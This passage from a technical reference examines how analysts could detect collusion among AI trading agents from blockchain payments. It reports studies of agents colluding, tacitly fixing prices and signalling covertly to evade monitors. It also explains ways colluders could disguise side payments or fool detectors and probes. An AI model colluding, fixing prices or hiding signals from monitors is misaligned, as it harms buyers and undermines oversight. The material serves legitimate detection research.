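- **Attestations** show that a trusted company has checked the user's identity. Hinkal accepts them from providers such as Coinbase and Binance, in the form of tokens that the user cannot transfer.

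A proof can also be convincing to only one recipient. In a scheme that Rizzini and colleagues discuss, a user proves to an exchange that at least one of three statements is true: her money comes from an approved set of deposits, she belongs to the exchange's compliance team, or a certain number of seconds have passed. The exchange knows that its own team did not make the proof and that the time has not yet passed, so the money must come from the approved set. If the proof leaks, nobody else can tell which statement made it valid.

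Screening at the time of deposit misses thefts that are discovered later. Rizzini and colleagues therefore propose that each private note carry a compressed record of the deposits it descends from, so that an authority can flag a deposit afterwards and the flag will also apply to notes descended from it. They store the record in a Bloom filter, which has a fixed size but can produce false matches, so a few notes with no link to a flagged deposit could appear tainted.

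Most of these tools check whether money is stolen. An operator can fake demand with clean money, so a proof of innocence would not expose the scheme. Identity attestations are more relevant, because a provider that had checked the operator behind each wallet could tell an auditor that fifty wallets had the same operator. *Toward Web 4.0* describes a proposed registry, ERC-7812, in which agents could prove facts such as a completed audit without revealing their full identity. Such a proof would not show that two agents had different operators. Viewing keys would let an auditor look for closed loops inside a pool, but only among the wallets whose keys the operator chose to hand over.

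## Collusion between agents with different owners

Address clustering looks for wallets with the same owner, so even a perfect clustering would not reveal collusion between separate firms. It would put two data sellers in separate clusters whether they compete or have agreed on a price.

What an analyst could find instead depends on how the agents coordinate:

| How they coordinate | What the payment graph may show | What else could explain it |
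|---|---|---|
| They pay one another | Transfers between competitors, or payments into a common fund | Competitors buy from each other or use the same service |
| They exchange messages but no money | Changes in prices, customers or timing | Costs or demand have changed |
| They settle into the same conduct without communicating | The same changes | Costs or demand have changed, and there may be no agreement to discover |

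### Colluders who pay one another

Suppose agents for three suppliers agree on which supplier will win a $1,000 order, and the winner pays the other two $50 each for not competing. The ledger shows the buyer's payment, followed by two transfers from the winner to its supposed competitors. An analyst who knew that all three had wanted the order would find the transfers suspicious, especially if the suppliers took turns winning and the payments changed direction each time.

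The winner could disguise the money by buying $50 worth of data from each rival, because a settlement does not record what the buyer got. Honest subcontracting would look much the same, since a supplier with a large order may pay competitors to do part of it. The suppliers could also pay each other by bank transfer, which would keep the evidence off the ledger.

Colluders may also use collateral to keep one another loyal. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding agents that report collusion, and considers how a group might deter its members from reporting. The group could demand collateral from each member and exclude any that refused. A member that reported the others would lose its deposit, which the group could share out or use to compensate those who had been punished.

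On a public ledger, such a fund might appear as several deposits into one address, followed by refunds. If the members' new wallets received their first money from the fund, a rule based on common funding would misclassify the cartel as a single firm.

### Colluders who only exchange messages

Messages between agents do not appear in a payment graph. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had coordinated through a message board. Researchers who study this kind of coordination usually set up the agents themselves, so they can read the messages and know what each agent was supposed to do.

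Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, gave teams of agents a shared task, such as dividing up software jobs, and opened a private channel between two randomly chosen members. They looked for collusion in the agents' choices by measuring regret. An agent's regret is the highest reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus the reward it did earn. If the two agents are helping each other at the team's expense, they should have less regret than the rest. The pair's advantage is therefore

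average regret of the others − average regret of the pair.

Here is an invented result for a team of four:

| Agent | Best available reward | Actual reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member of the pair | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Second member of the pair | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First outsider | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Second outsider | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The outsiders average 2.5 and the pair 0.5, which gives the pair an advantage of 2.

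Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models with instructions that did not mention collusion. The private channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of them, barely more than expected by chance. On average the advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the channel may not have affected what the agents did. Its effect on what they wrote was clearer. A language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and its scores were 0.51 points higher when the channel was open. Some of that increase could be ordinary cooperation, because a 2 on one of the scales stands for mild coordination that may be normal.

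When Nakamura and colleagues told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. They also ran GPT-4.1-mini 50 times without that instruction and found an average increase of 2.18. They chose this model because it had shown a large effect in the first test, so the result is weak evidence about other models.

Regret would be hard to calculate from payments. Nakamura and colleagues knew which agents formed the pair and had written the rule that determined every reward. An analyst studying a ledger would have to guess which agents were in the group, and would also need to know what each seller could have earned at prices it never charged.

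Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested whether collusion continues once the reason for it has gone. Two agents each check a piece of code, then judge whether the other did its check correctly. The rules let an agent accept the other's work only after reading the complete log, which runs to at least 2,000 characters, but a message can hold only 200. Agents earn points for correct judgements, and accepting usually pays. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both accepted anyway, saved each pair's history after the second such episode, and resumed it under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

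| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stopped, and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| A fresh agent replaced one of the pair, rewards continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| A fresh agent replaced one of the pair, rewards stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards stopped and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

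In the fourth row, the remaining member of the pair still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its judgements, depending on the model, but the newcomer never did. These rates come from only 15 histories per model, all from pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, so they may be too high for pairs in general.

If trading agents behave in a similar way, an analyst could not rule out collusion between two sellers just because they had stopped gaining from it. An operator can also wipe an agent's memory and leave it with the same wallet, which could confuse the analyst because the ledger would show a long-standing pattern ending for no visible reason.

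"Collusion" may be too strong a word for what these agents did. In a side test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked the colluding agents whether the complete log had arrived, and they never falsely said yes in 60 answers. The agents broke a rule that was impossible to follow, but they did not hide that they had broken it. Cahyono and Nakamura's team ran all the agents, so neither experiment involved different owners with money at stake.

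### The same buyers at a higher price

Sellers can also reach high prices without exchanging messages. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two AI agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, and they could communicate only through the prices they set.

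Two benchmarks help to interpret the results. At the competitive price of $1.47, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price of $1.93, the two sellers' combined profit is as high as possible. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, which repeats the experiment, gives the formula for demand. When both sellers charge p dollars, each sells

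100E ÷ (2E + 1) units, where E = e^(4(2 − p)).

Each unit costs the seller $1, which gives these figures per seller and period:

| | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.473 | $1.925 |
| Units sold | 47.1 | 36.5 |
| Money received | $69.4 | $70.2 |
| Profit | $22.3 | $33.7 |

Profit rises by 51%, but revenue rises by only about 1%. Suppose ten buyers each pay both sellers once per period for everything they bought. The graph has 20 edges at either price, and the average payment rises from $6.94 to $7.02. The buyers get about a fifth less for their money, but the ledger doesn't record quantities, so the analyst would see almost no difference.

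The change would be easier to see if buyers paid for each unit separately, as they often do with x402. Payments would then be 31% larger and 23% fewer. Some buyers might also leave the market, which would remove edges from the graph.

However, a rise in costs could produce the same payments. If each unit cost the sellers about $1.53 instead of $1, the competitive price would be $1.925, and each seller would still sell 36.5 units. An analyst might be able to check this if the sellers bought their own supplies on the same ledger. Otherwise she has the problem that *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes for trading agents, whose order records show what an agent ordered but not why.

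### What the pricing experiments found

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment with GPT-4, 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed profitability than when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and the profitability instructions also brought profits close to the monopoly level.

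The agents set high prices partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues restarted some runs from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, the agent then set a higher price. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results also hold for the newer model GPT-5.2 and that agents behave similarly in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.

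Garra's reproduction with DeepSeek-V3.1 found a weaker effect. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit-focused instructions and 29% with the other instructions. They exceeded the monopoly level in only about 5% of the profit-focused runs.

Garra also measured how closely each seller followed its rival's previous price. Following a rival's price can be a sign of collusion, because sellers may keep prices high by punishing anyone who cuts them. When a rival's previous price was a dollar higher, agents with profit-focused instructions charged about 8 cents more, and agents with the other instructions charged about 17 cents more. The second group followed rivals more closely but had lower prices, which on average were below the competitive level. A screen that looked only for sellers who copy each other's price changes would have flagged the wrong group.

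A new competitor may provide a better test. Garra added a third seller that chose random prices around $1.47. This entrant lowers the competitive price for the two AI sellers only from $1.47 to about $1.38. With profit-focused instructions, the AI sellers' average price was $1.73 without the entrant and $1.33 with it. An analyst can often see a new seller arrive on a ledger, and a price cut much larger than competition would explain might suggest that earlier prices were too high. However, Garra had only seven runs of each kind and compared separate markets instead of adding the entrant partway through.

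Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. Agents that chose a new price every period after reading the full price history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high when they faced copies of themselves, while agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price.

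Mixed markets sometimes developed a pattern easily mistaken for competition. One agent held a high price while the other learned to charge a little less and took the sales. The first then either cut its price briefly to win some customers or went back to the maximum. Both sellers could keep their prices above cost this way. A ledger would show buyers switching back and forth between two sellers that undercut each other, so a search for suspiciously stable prices or market shares would probably miss the pattern.

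High prices can also mean that sellers are still learning. Bichler and colleagues also tested older pricing algorithms. When sellers learned only from their own results, markets took a median of 600,000 periods to settle near the competitive price, or about 14 months if sellers changed prices once a minute.

Cahyono ran into a similar problem in a small pilot of the same duopoly with GPT-6-Luna. Prices in three of five markets settled in a band around the monopoly price, and in the other two they stayed above that band. When new agents replaced the sellers, they opened near the highest price allowed, which ended the supposed collusion but raised prices further. Cahyono concluded that the pilot was not a usable test because new agents did not start out competing.

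Identical prices are weak evidence as well. In Cahyono's pilot of an auction market, five sellers could chat with one another, and in every session all five asked the same price each hour. Yet in four of the five sessions, goods traded between $86.68 and $90.50, near the competitive price of $90. The sellers kept matching prices after Cahyono wiped their memories and their chat, because they could read the public record of trades. A blockchain gives sellers a similar record, at least when each payment is for one unit of a known product, so the transparency that helps an analyst could also help sellers keep their prices aligned.

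Some silent coordination would change who pays whom. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which AI firms selling several products divided the market without communicating directly. If two sellers had both offered weather and shipping data, and one ended up with all the weather customers and the other with all the shipping customers, some edges would disappear from the graph. But sellers also specialise in what they do best, which would remove the same edges.

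### Combining messages, tool calls and timing

Firms whose agents meet on a shared platform cannot normally inspect one another's models. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for a monitor that also lacks this access. In one of its examples, suppliers' agents bid for contracts on a platform and use the wording or timing of their bids to signal who should win. The signal can be very small, since two bits are enough to pick one of four suppliers.

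The detector looks at a wider range of evidence than payments provide:

- It checks whether what an agent writes helps to predict the outcome, such as who wins, over many repeated runs.
- It shuffles the agents' identities and checks whether the real pattern of outcomes stands out from the shuffled ones.
- It compares the agents' wording with that of normal messages.
- It looks for unusual timing between messages.
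- It looks for unusual sequences of tool calls, which are requests that an agent makes to outside software.

A model combines the results into one score. The threshold comes from control episodes without collusion, so the false alarm rate depends on how closely those episodes resemble the real ones.

Ghanem labels all the result figures in the paper as illustrative placeholders, to be replaced by measurements. The work therefore provides no evidence yet of how much messages and tool calls would add to payment data. What it does provide is a mathematical limit on any detector:

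detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + √(ε ÷ 2).

Here ε is the relative entropy between normal and colluding behaviour, a measure of how different they are in the monitor's data. If ε is 0.005 and the false alarm rate is 1%, no method can catch more than 6% of colluding groups.

Evidence can build up, however. If each round of trading independently adds 0.005 to ε, then ε is 0.5 after 100 rounds and the limit rises to 51%. On a public ledger, an analyst could use years of payments. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a real detector could do much worse. The detector also looks for hidden signals, which sellers don't need if they match public prices.

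A payment graph contains only some of the data that Ghanem's detector uses. An analyst can see who received money and when, but not the wording of the bids or most of the tool calls. A marketplace operator that kept its own logs would be better placed to run the detector.

### Screens for bid-rigging in public procurement

Competition researchers faced a similar problem long before AI agents began to trade. In bid-rigging, firms that should compete for a public contract agree in advance who will win, and the others deliberately bid too high or don't bid. Tomašev and colleagues cite three works from this field, by Wachs and Kertész (2019), Potin and colleagues (2023) and Imhof and colleagues (2025), when they suggest searching an agent market's transactions for price-fixing.

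A network screen for bid-rigging typically links firms that bid for the same contracts. It then looks for groups of firms that repeatedly bid against one another and seldom face outsiders. Such a group can more easily keep an agreement, because its members soon notice cheating and few other firms are there to undercut them. The screen treats the firms as separate and examines how they behave towards one another, so it is a closer precedent for this problem than address clustering.

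Procurement records also include losing bids, which a payment graph lacks. If three suppliers bid on each of 12 contracts, the procurement record can list 36 bids, while a ledger would show only the 12 payments to winners. An analyst with only the payments couldn't tell which firms had competed for a contract or how far apart their bids were.

She could still look for suppliers that take turns. Suppose each of the three wins four contracts. There are 34,650 possible orders of winners, and only six are strict rotations. If every order were equally likely, a strict rotation would occur by chance about once in 5,775 times. But a buyer's agent might deliberately rotate its purchases to avoid depending on one supplier, which would produce the same payments.

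For services sold through x402, an analyst could collect some of the missing information by requesting and recording competing sellers' prices every hour. These records would show what the sellers who lost a sale had been charging. She would have to decide which services are similar enough to compare, and sellers could quote her a different price from the one they give their customers. She would still need evidence that the sellers have different owners.

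## Known answers, controls and error rates in a test of detection

To measure how often a detection method is wrong, a researcher needs cases in which she already knows who owned the wallets and who had agreed to what. A public blockchain is a good field site because it involves real money and people with something to gain, and its ledger shows every transfer. But it can't yet be used to measure error rates, because it doesn't record who controls a wallet, whether an AI runs it, or whether the parties agreed to collude.

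The shortage is older than agent payments. Möser and Narayanan complained in 2021 that studies of new Bitcoin rules often described the resulting clusters without measuring their accuracy. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* called in 2019 for a standard set of verified wallets, so that examiners could attach error rates to clustering as they do to other forensic methods. No such set exists for agents, and the available substitutes each lack something:

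| Source of answers | Who controls each wallet | AI or person | Secret agreements | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging wallets by their payments | No | No | No | Yes |
| Published lists of suspected Sybils | No | No | No | Yes |
| Treasuries that agent projects have made public | Yes, if the project is truthful | Only the project's claim | No | Yes |
| Transfers from investigated thefts | Partly | No | No | Yes |
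| Simulated markets | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the program logs messages | No |

### Labels from people and from other detectors

Ling and colleagues chose the 500 payers in their labelled sample to cover the full range of payment volumes. The seven annotators' agreement score of 0.651 is a Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

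Two people who assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as the majority labels, would agree on about 43% of payers. A kappa of 0.651 therefore means that two annotators typically agreed on about 80% of payers.

High agreement doesn't make the labels correct. All seven annotators could have mistaken legitimate automation for manufactured traffic, and a model that learned this mistake from their labels would be scored as correct for repeating it.

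Lists of suspected Sybils, such as the Hop list that Bartnicki and Chudziak used, have a similar weakness if their compilers looked for the same habits as the detector. Such lists can also lower the score of a better detector, because a Sybil missing from the list is treated as an ordinary user and detecting it is counted as a false positive.

Bartnicki and Chudziak removed telltale contracts, and with them a quarter of all transactions, but this step can't correct a wrong label. An analyst with unlabelled wallets could not repeat it, because it uses the labels. Bartnicki and Chudziak also did not test the method on a second airdrop.

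Validation is circular when the labelers relied on the same evidence as the detector. The best protection is to take the labels from records that the detector doesn't use, such as a company's account database. Lubbertsen and colleagues met this standard by using data from seized servers. Even so, Chainalysis's coverage differed among the three services and changed over time, so a test with reliable labels on one service is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on another.

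### Wallets with a public owner

Some agent projects publish their own addresses. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) surveyed over 1,900 AI-branded cryptocurrency projects and analysed 11 Solana treasuries, the wallets that hold the money a project invests. They identified the addresses from project documents, official announcements and blockchain explorers. These labels do not depend on the pattern of payments, so they are more independent than the annotators' judgements.

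The 11 treasury addresses would still be a poor test of clustering. They form 55 pairs, and because each project has one treasury, the two addresses in each pair supposedly have different owners. An analyst could check whether a rule wrongly merges any of them, but not whether it finds wallets that do share an owner. She also can't be sure that the projects are independent. One treasury, bAInance Labs, had the token of kotopia, another project on the list, among its largest holdings. That could be an ordinary investment or a sign of closer ties.

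It is also unclear whether an AI controlled the treasuries. In a wider sample of ten projects, Yu and colleagues found public addresses for four, but could not verify whether software or a person had started the trades in any of them. ElizaOS, the software behind several of the treasuries, is open source, but its users don't have to publish how they configure their agents. Core contributors to ElizaOS and to Virtuals Protocol, another agent platform, said in interviews that truly autonomous trading was rare. A list of "agent wallets" built from public claims may therefore include many that people operate by hand.

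Researchers can also create known answers by making the transactions themselves. *Unmixing the mix* (2025) describes test transactions through two Bitcoin mixing services, following an approach that Möser and colleagues used in 2013. The researchers knew where their money entered and left each service. Such a test shows how a service handles a cooperative customer, but not what a determined operator would do to avoid detection.

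### Real thefts and simulated markets

The largest collection of realistic cases comes from money laundering. Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AMLBench*, assembled 24 cryptocurrency security incidents from 2018 to 2025, with 5.05 million Ethereum transfers. An AI agent starts from a few known transfers, searches the rest, and submits those it believes belong to the case. Three of the results, all with the model GPT-6 Astra, show how much a score depends on the case:

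| Case | Transfers | Labelled as laundering | Submitted by the agent | Submissions that were right | Labelled transfers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance | 50 | 45 | 45 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Bitpoint | 7,439 | 52 | 648 | 7.6% | 94.2% |
| Bybit | 2.62 million | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94.2% | 1.0% |

A program that submitted all 50 Uranium Finance transfers without reading them would have been right 90% of the time, so the agent's result there is less impressive than it looks. At Bitpoint the agent found 49 of the 52 labelled transfers but also submitted 599 others. At Bybit nearly everything it submitted was right, but it missed 99% of the labelled transfers. Over the 24 cases, an average of 80.8% of submissions were right and 59.7% of labelled transfers were found, but these averages hide the differences between cases.

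The labels come from two earlier studies that traced money outwards from public reports and known addresses. A program that traces money in the same way will tend to agree with them, including where they are wrong. Some apparent misses also depend on how a miss is defined. In the Lendf.Me case, the agent saw 193 labelled transfers that it did not submit, and 192 of them had a value of zero.

*AMLBench* labels transfers rather than owners, which is its main limitation for studying hidden coordination. The label is the same whether two addresses in a laundering chain belong to one thief or to a thief and a paid helper. The benchmark can therefore test whether a program follows money well, but not whether it can tell one owner from two partners.

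Simulated markets have the opposite strengths. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built an online marketplace in which GPT-4o agents are both buyers and sellers. For each product, a seller privately chooses a true quality and an advertised quality, and the buyer learns the true one only after paying. The seller's profit on a unit is

price for the advertised quality − cost of the true quality − any deposit lost to a successful complaint.

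The program stores both qualities and any messages between sellers, so a researcher can identify every false claim and who made it, which no ledger allows. But budgets reset each round, and the sellers have no wallets to fund or conceal. A detector trained on this data would see no exchange withdrawals, custodians or facilitators. The collusion experiments described earlier, in which researchers also ran every agent, have the same gap.

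### When most wallets are honest

Even with perfect labels, a detector's score on a test set can be a poor guide to its performance on a ledger, because coordinated wallets may be much rarer there. Suppose a detector finds 90% of coordinated wallets (its recall) and flags 1% of honest ones (its false alarm rate). Here is what it would produce among 10,000 wallets:

| Coordinated wallets | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
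|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | about 100 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. If a share p of wallets is coordinated, the recall is r and the false alarm rate is f, then the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

rp ÷ [rp + f(1 − p)].

For 90% of flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% if 100 wallets were coordinated, and to about 0.01% if 10 were.

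The problem is worse for methods that compare wallets in pairs. Ten thousand wallets form about 50 million pairs. If the 100 coordinated wallets all belong to one ring, they form 4,950 pairs. With the same error rates, the detector would correctly flag 4,455 pairs and wrongly flag about 500,000.

Published scores often come from samples in which positives are much more common than they may be on a ledger. Of the 438 payers with clear labels in the census, 64% were non-organic. When the simplest of the three models trained on these labels flagged a payer in that sample, it was correct 89% of the time, but the reported figures imply that it also flagged about 19% of organic payers. If only 1% of payers were non-organic, its precision would fall from 89% to about 4%. Manufactured traffic on x402 is clearly more common than that, but rings of colluding sellers may not be. Bartnicki and Chudziak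 made Sybils a third of each test sample, although only 12% of the wallets in the full dataset were Sybils.

A precision of 48% may be good enough for choosing which wallets to investigate, but not for freezing anyone's money. If a second test had the same error rates and made independent errors, it would keep 81 coordinated wallets and about one honest wallet from the 189 flagged in the middle row. Independence is difficult to achieve because the same honest behavior can trigger both tests. For example, a custodian that funds its customers' wallets on one morning and runs them on one schedule would trigger both a funding test and a timing test.

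Low false alarm rates are also hard to measure. If a detector raises no alarms in n independent honest cases, the researcher can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 honest cases without an alarm, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. Fifty wallets from one firm do not count as fifty independent cases, because whatever makes the detector flag one of them will probably make it flag the rest.

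### Choosing the honest cases

The choice of honest cases matters as much as their number, as a study of a different kind of detector shows. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) examined probes, small classifiers used to detect collusion from a language model's internal activity. Groups of three to eight agents discussed a case and voted between two options. In some groups, one or more agents had secret instructions to push the worse option.

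Earlier tests had compared agents that had such instructions with agents that did not. A probe could score perfectly on those tests just by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instructions and the same private invitation, along with a note that they had decided to refuse. The table shows how well probes separated colluders from these decliners, where an AUC of 0.5 is chance:

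| Probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trained by the published method, without decliners | 0.46 |
| Trained with decliners among the honest examples | 1.00 |
| The same probe, after removal of the instructions and private messages | 0.61 |

The third row shows that the probe was mostly responding to the instructions and the note, so the result in the second row is not the solution it appears to be. A different type of detector, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt from its published description, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of decliners, compared with 19% of agents without extra instructions.

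They found two other ways to get a misleading score. A rule that flagged any group with a vote for the worse option reached an AUC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote, so even a capable monitor that read only the public discussion had almost nothing to find.

Mohsin and Rahman also measured recall at a fixed false alarm rate, which can be low even when the AUC is high. One probe, trained on agents that had been free to join or refuse, had an AUC of 0.91 for detecting colluding groups but caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Thresholds also transferred poorly between tasks. For their strongest probe, a threshold set for 1% false alarms on committee votes produced 2.5% on software reviews, and one set on software reviews produced 4.0% on committee votes. Among 9,900 honest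 wallets, a rate of 2.5% instead of 1% would mean about 248 false flags instead of 99.

A ledger analyst can't use these probes, because they need access to the internals of every agent's model. They also may not work on collusion that begins without instructions, since one scored no better than chance on recorded episodes of it. But the same mistakes are easy to make with wallets. Suppose researchers create fifty colluding wallets on the same day, fund each with $20, and take their honest examples from ordinary traffic. A detector could find every colluder by looking for new wallets with $20. If the test data includes the colluders' final division of the profits, a detector may rely on that and find nothing until the scheme is over.

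### A proposed experiment with known operators

The following design is this reference's own proposal, and it has no results yet. It would recruit 400 operators and place their agents in 160 small markets on a network such as Base. Each market has three agents that sell the same kind of data through x402, each with its own wallet. Buying agents run by the researchers choose among the three and pay real stablecoins, and the sellers keep their profits. There are eight types of market, with 20 of each:

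| Type of market | Operators | Secret agreement between operators | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fleet: one firm funds all three sellers and says so | 1 | No | Whether the method treats common control as collusion |
| Fake demand: one operator's sellers pose as one another's customers | 1 | No | Whether the method finds a concealed owner |
| Shared custodian: one treasury funds three strangers' wallets | 3 | No | Whether shared funding causes false links |
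| Same software: strangers use one model, framework and schedule | 3 | No | Whether similar behaviour causes false links |
| Open subcontracting: rivals buy from each other to fill orders | 3 | No | Whether payments between rivals cause false alarms |
| Invited and declined: sellers get an offer to fix prices and refuse | 3 | No | Whether the method detects the offer or the agreement |
| Price-fixing with side payments | 3 | Yes | Whether the method finds collusion that leaves transfers |
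| Price-fixing without side payments | 3 | Yes | Whether the method finds collusion from prices and sales alone |

The researchers assign operators to markets at random and require all wallets to be equally new. Starting sums, software and schedules vary in the same way in every type of market, except where the type fixes them. All sellers have a private message channel, which honest groups use for harmless matters such as reporting outages. In half the markets of each type, the researchers raise the sellers' supply costs partway through, so a higher selling price is not a sure sign of collusion.

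The privacy condition works in the same way. In half the markets of each type, operators fund their wallets through a shielded pool, and in the other half they fund them directly. Honest operators use the pool as often as colluders, so a method gains nothing by treating pool use as evidence of collusion. Comparing recall between the two halves would show how much the pool reduces detection.

Before the first payment, the researchers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of operators and assignments so that anyone can later check that the list hasn't changed. Private logs then record who accepted an offer and when. Failed attempts at price-fixing still count as attempts. Teams testing a method receive the sellers' addresses and the public ledger and must answer after two, four and eight weeks. They then receive the buyers' request logs and answer again, which would show how much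 information the ledger lacks.

Each team answers two separate questions:

- **Common control:** which wallets have the same operator?
- **Collusion:** in which markets did different operators secretly agree on prices?

For a price-fixing market, the correct answers are three operators and an agreement between them. A method that puts all three wallets into one cluster picks up a real connection, but it gets the number of operators wrong, and the cluster alone doesn't count as detecting the agreement. For the fake-demand market, the correct answers are one operator and no collusion between operators. The test reports every method's recall at the same false alarm rate, separately for each type of market, so that good results on easy cases don't hide failures on hard ones.

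Teams may tune their methods on half the operators, and the researchers test those methods on the other half. All of an operator's wallets stay in the same half, as do all the operators in a market. Otherwise a method tuned on one operator's habit of sending $17.35 could identify her in the test by that amount. Some agent frameworks appear only in the test half. Teams must fix their thresholds before they see the test data.

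If buyers make 2,000 one-cent purchases from each of the 480 sellers, the payments would total $9,600, most of which the participants would keep. At Coinbase's price of $0.001 per transaction, facilitator fees would be at most about $960. Recruiting and paying 400 operators would cost much more. Price-fixing is illegal in many countries, so the researchers would also need legal advice and the participants' consent. The sellers should serve only the researchers' own buyers. Publishing the addresses after the test would let others exclude the payments from x402 statistics.

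A first run of this size could compare methods but could not show that any of them is safe to use. The test half would contain 60 markets without collusion, and even if a method raised no false alarms on them, its true rate of false alarms could be as high as 5%. Supporting a rate of 1% would take about 300 such markets in the test half. The test half would also contain only ten markets with price-fixing and no side payments. A method that found nine of those could have a true recall anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

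The volunteers could also behave differently from operators who have chosen to deceive. Paying a bonus to every group that escapes suspicion, honest or not, would give colluders a reason to hide without making the bonus itself a clue. A later run could let operators decide whether to accept an offer, as Mohsin and Rahman did with some of their agents.

Ordinary traffic could provide one more check, although nobody knows which groups in it are coordinating. Suppose a method with its threshold already fixed flags 2% of comparable groups of sellers on the open network. If at least half of those groups are honest, the method's false alarm rate there is at most 4%, because even if every flag were wrong, the flagged groups would make up no more than 4% of the honest ones.
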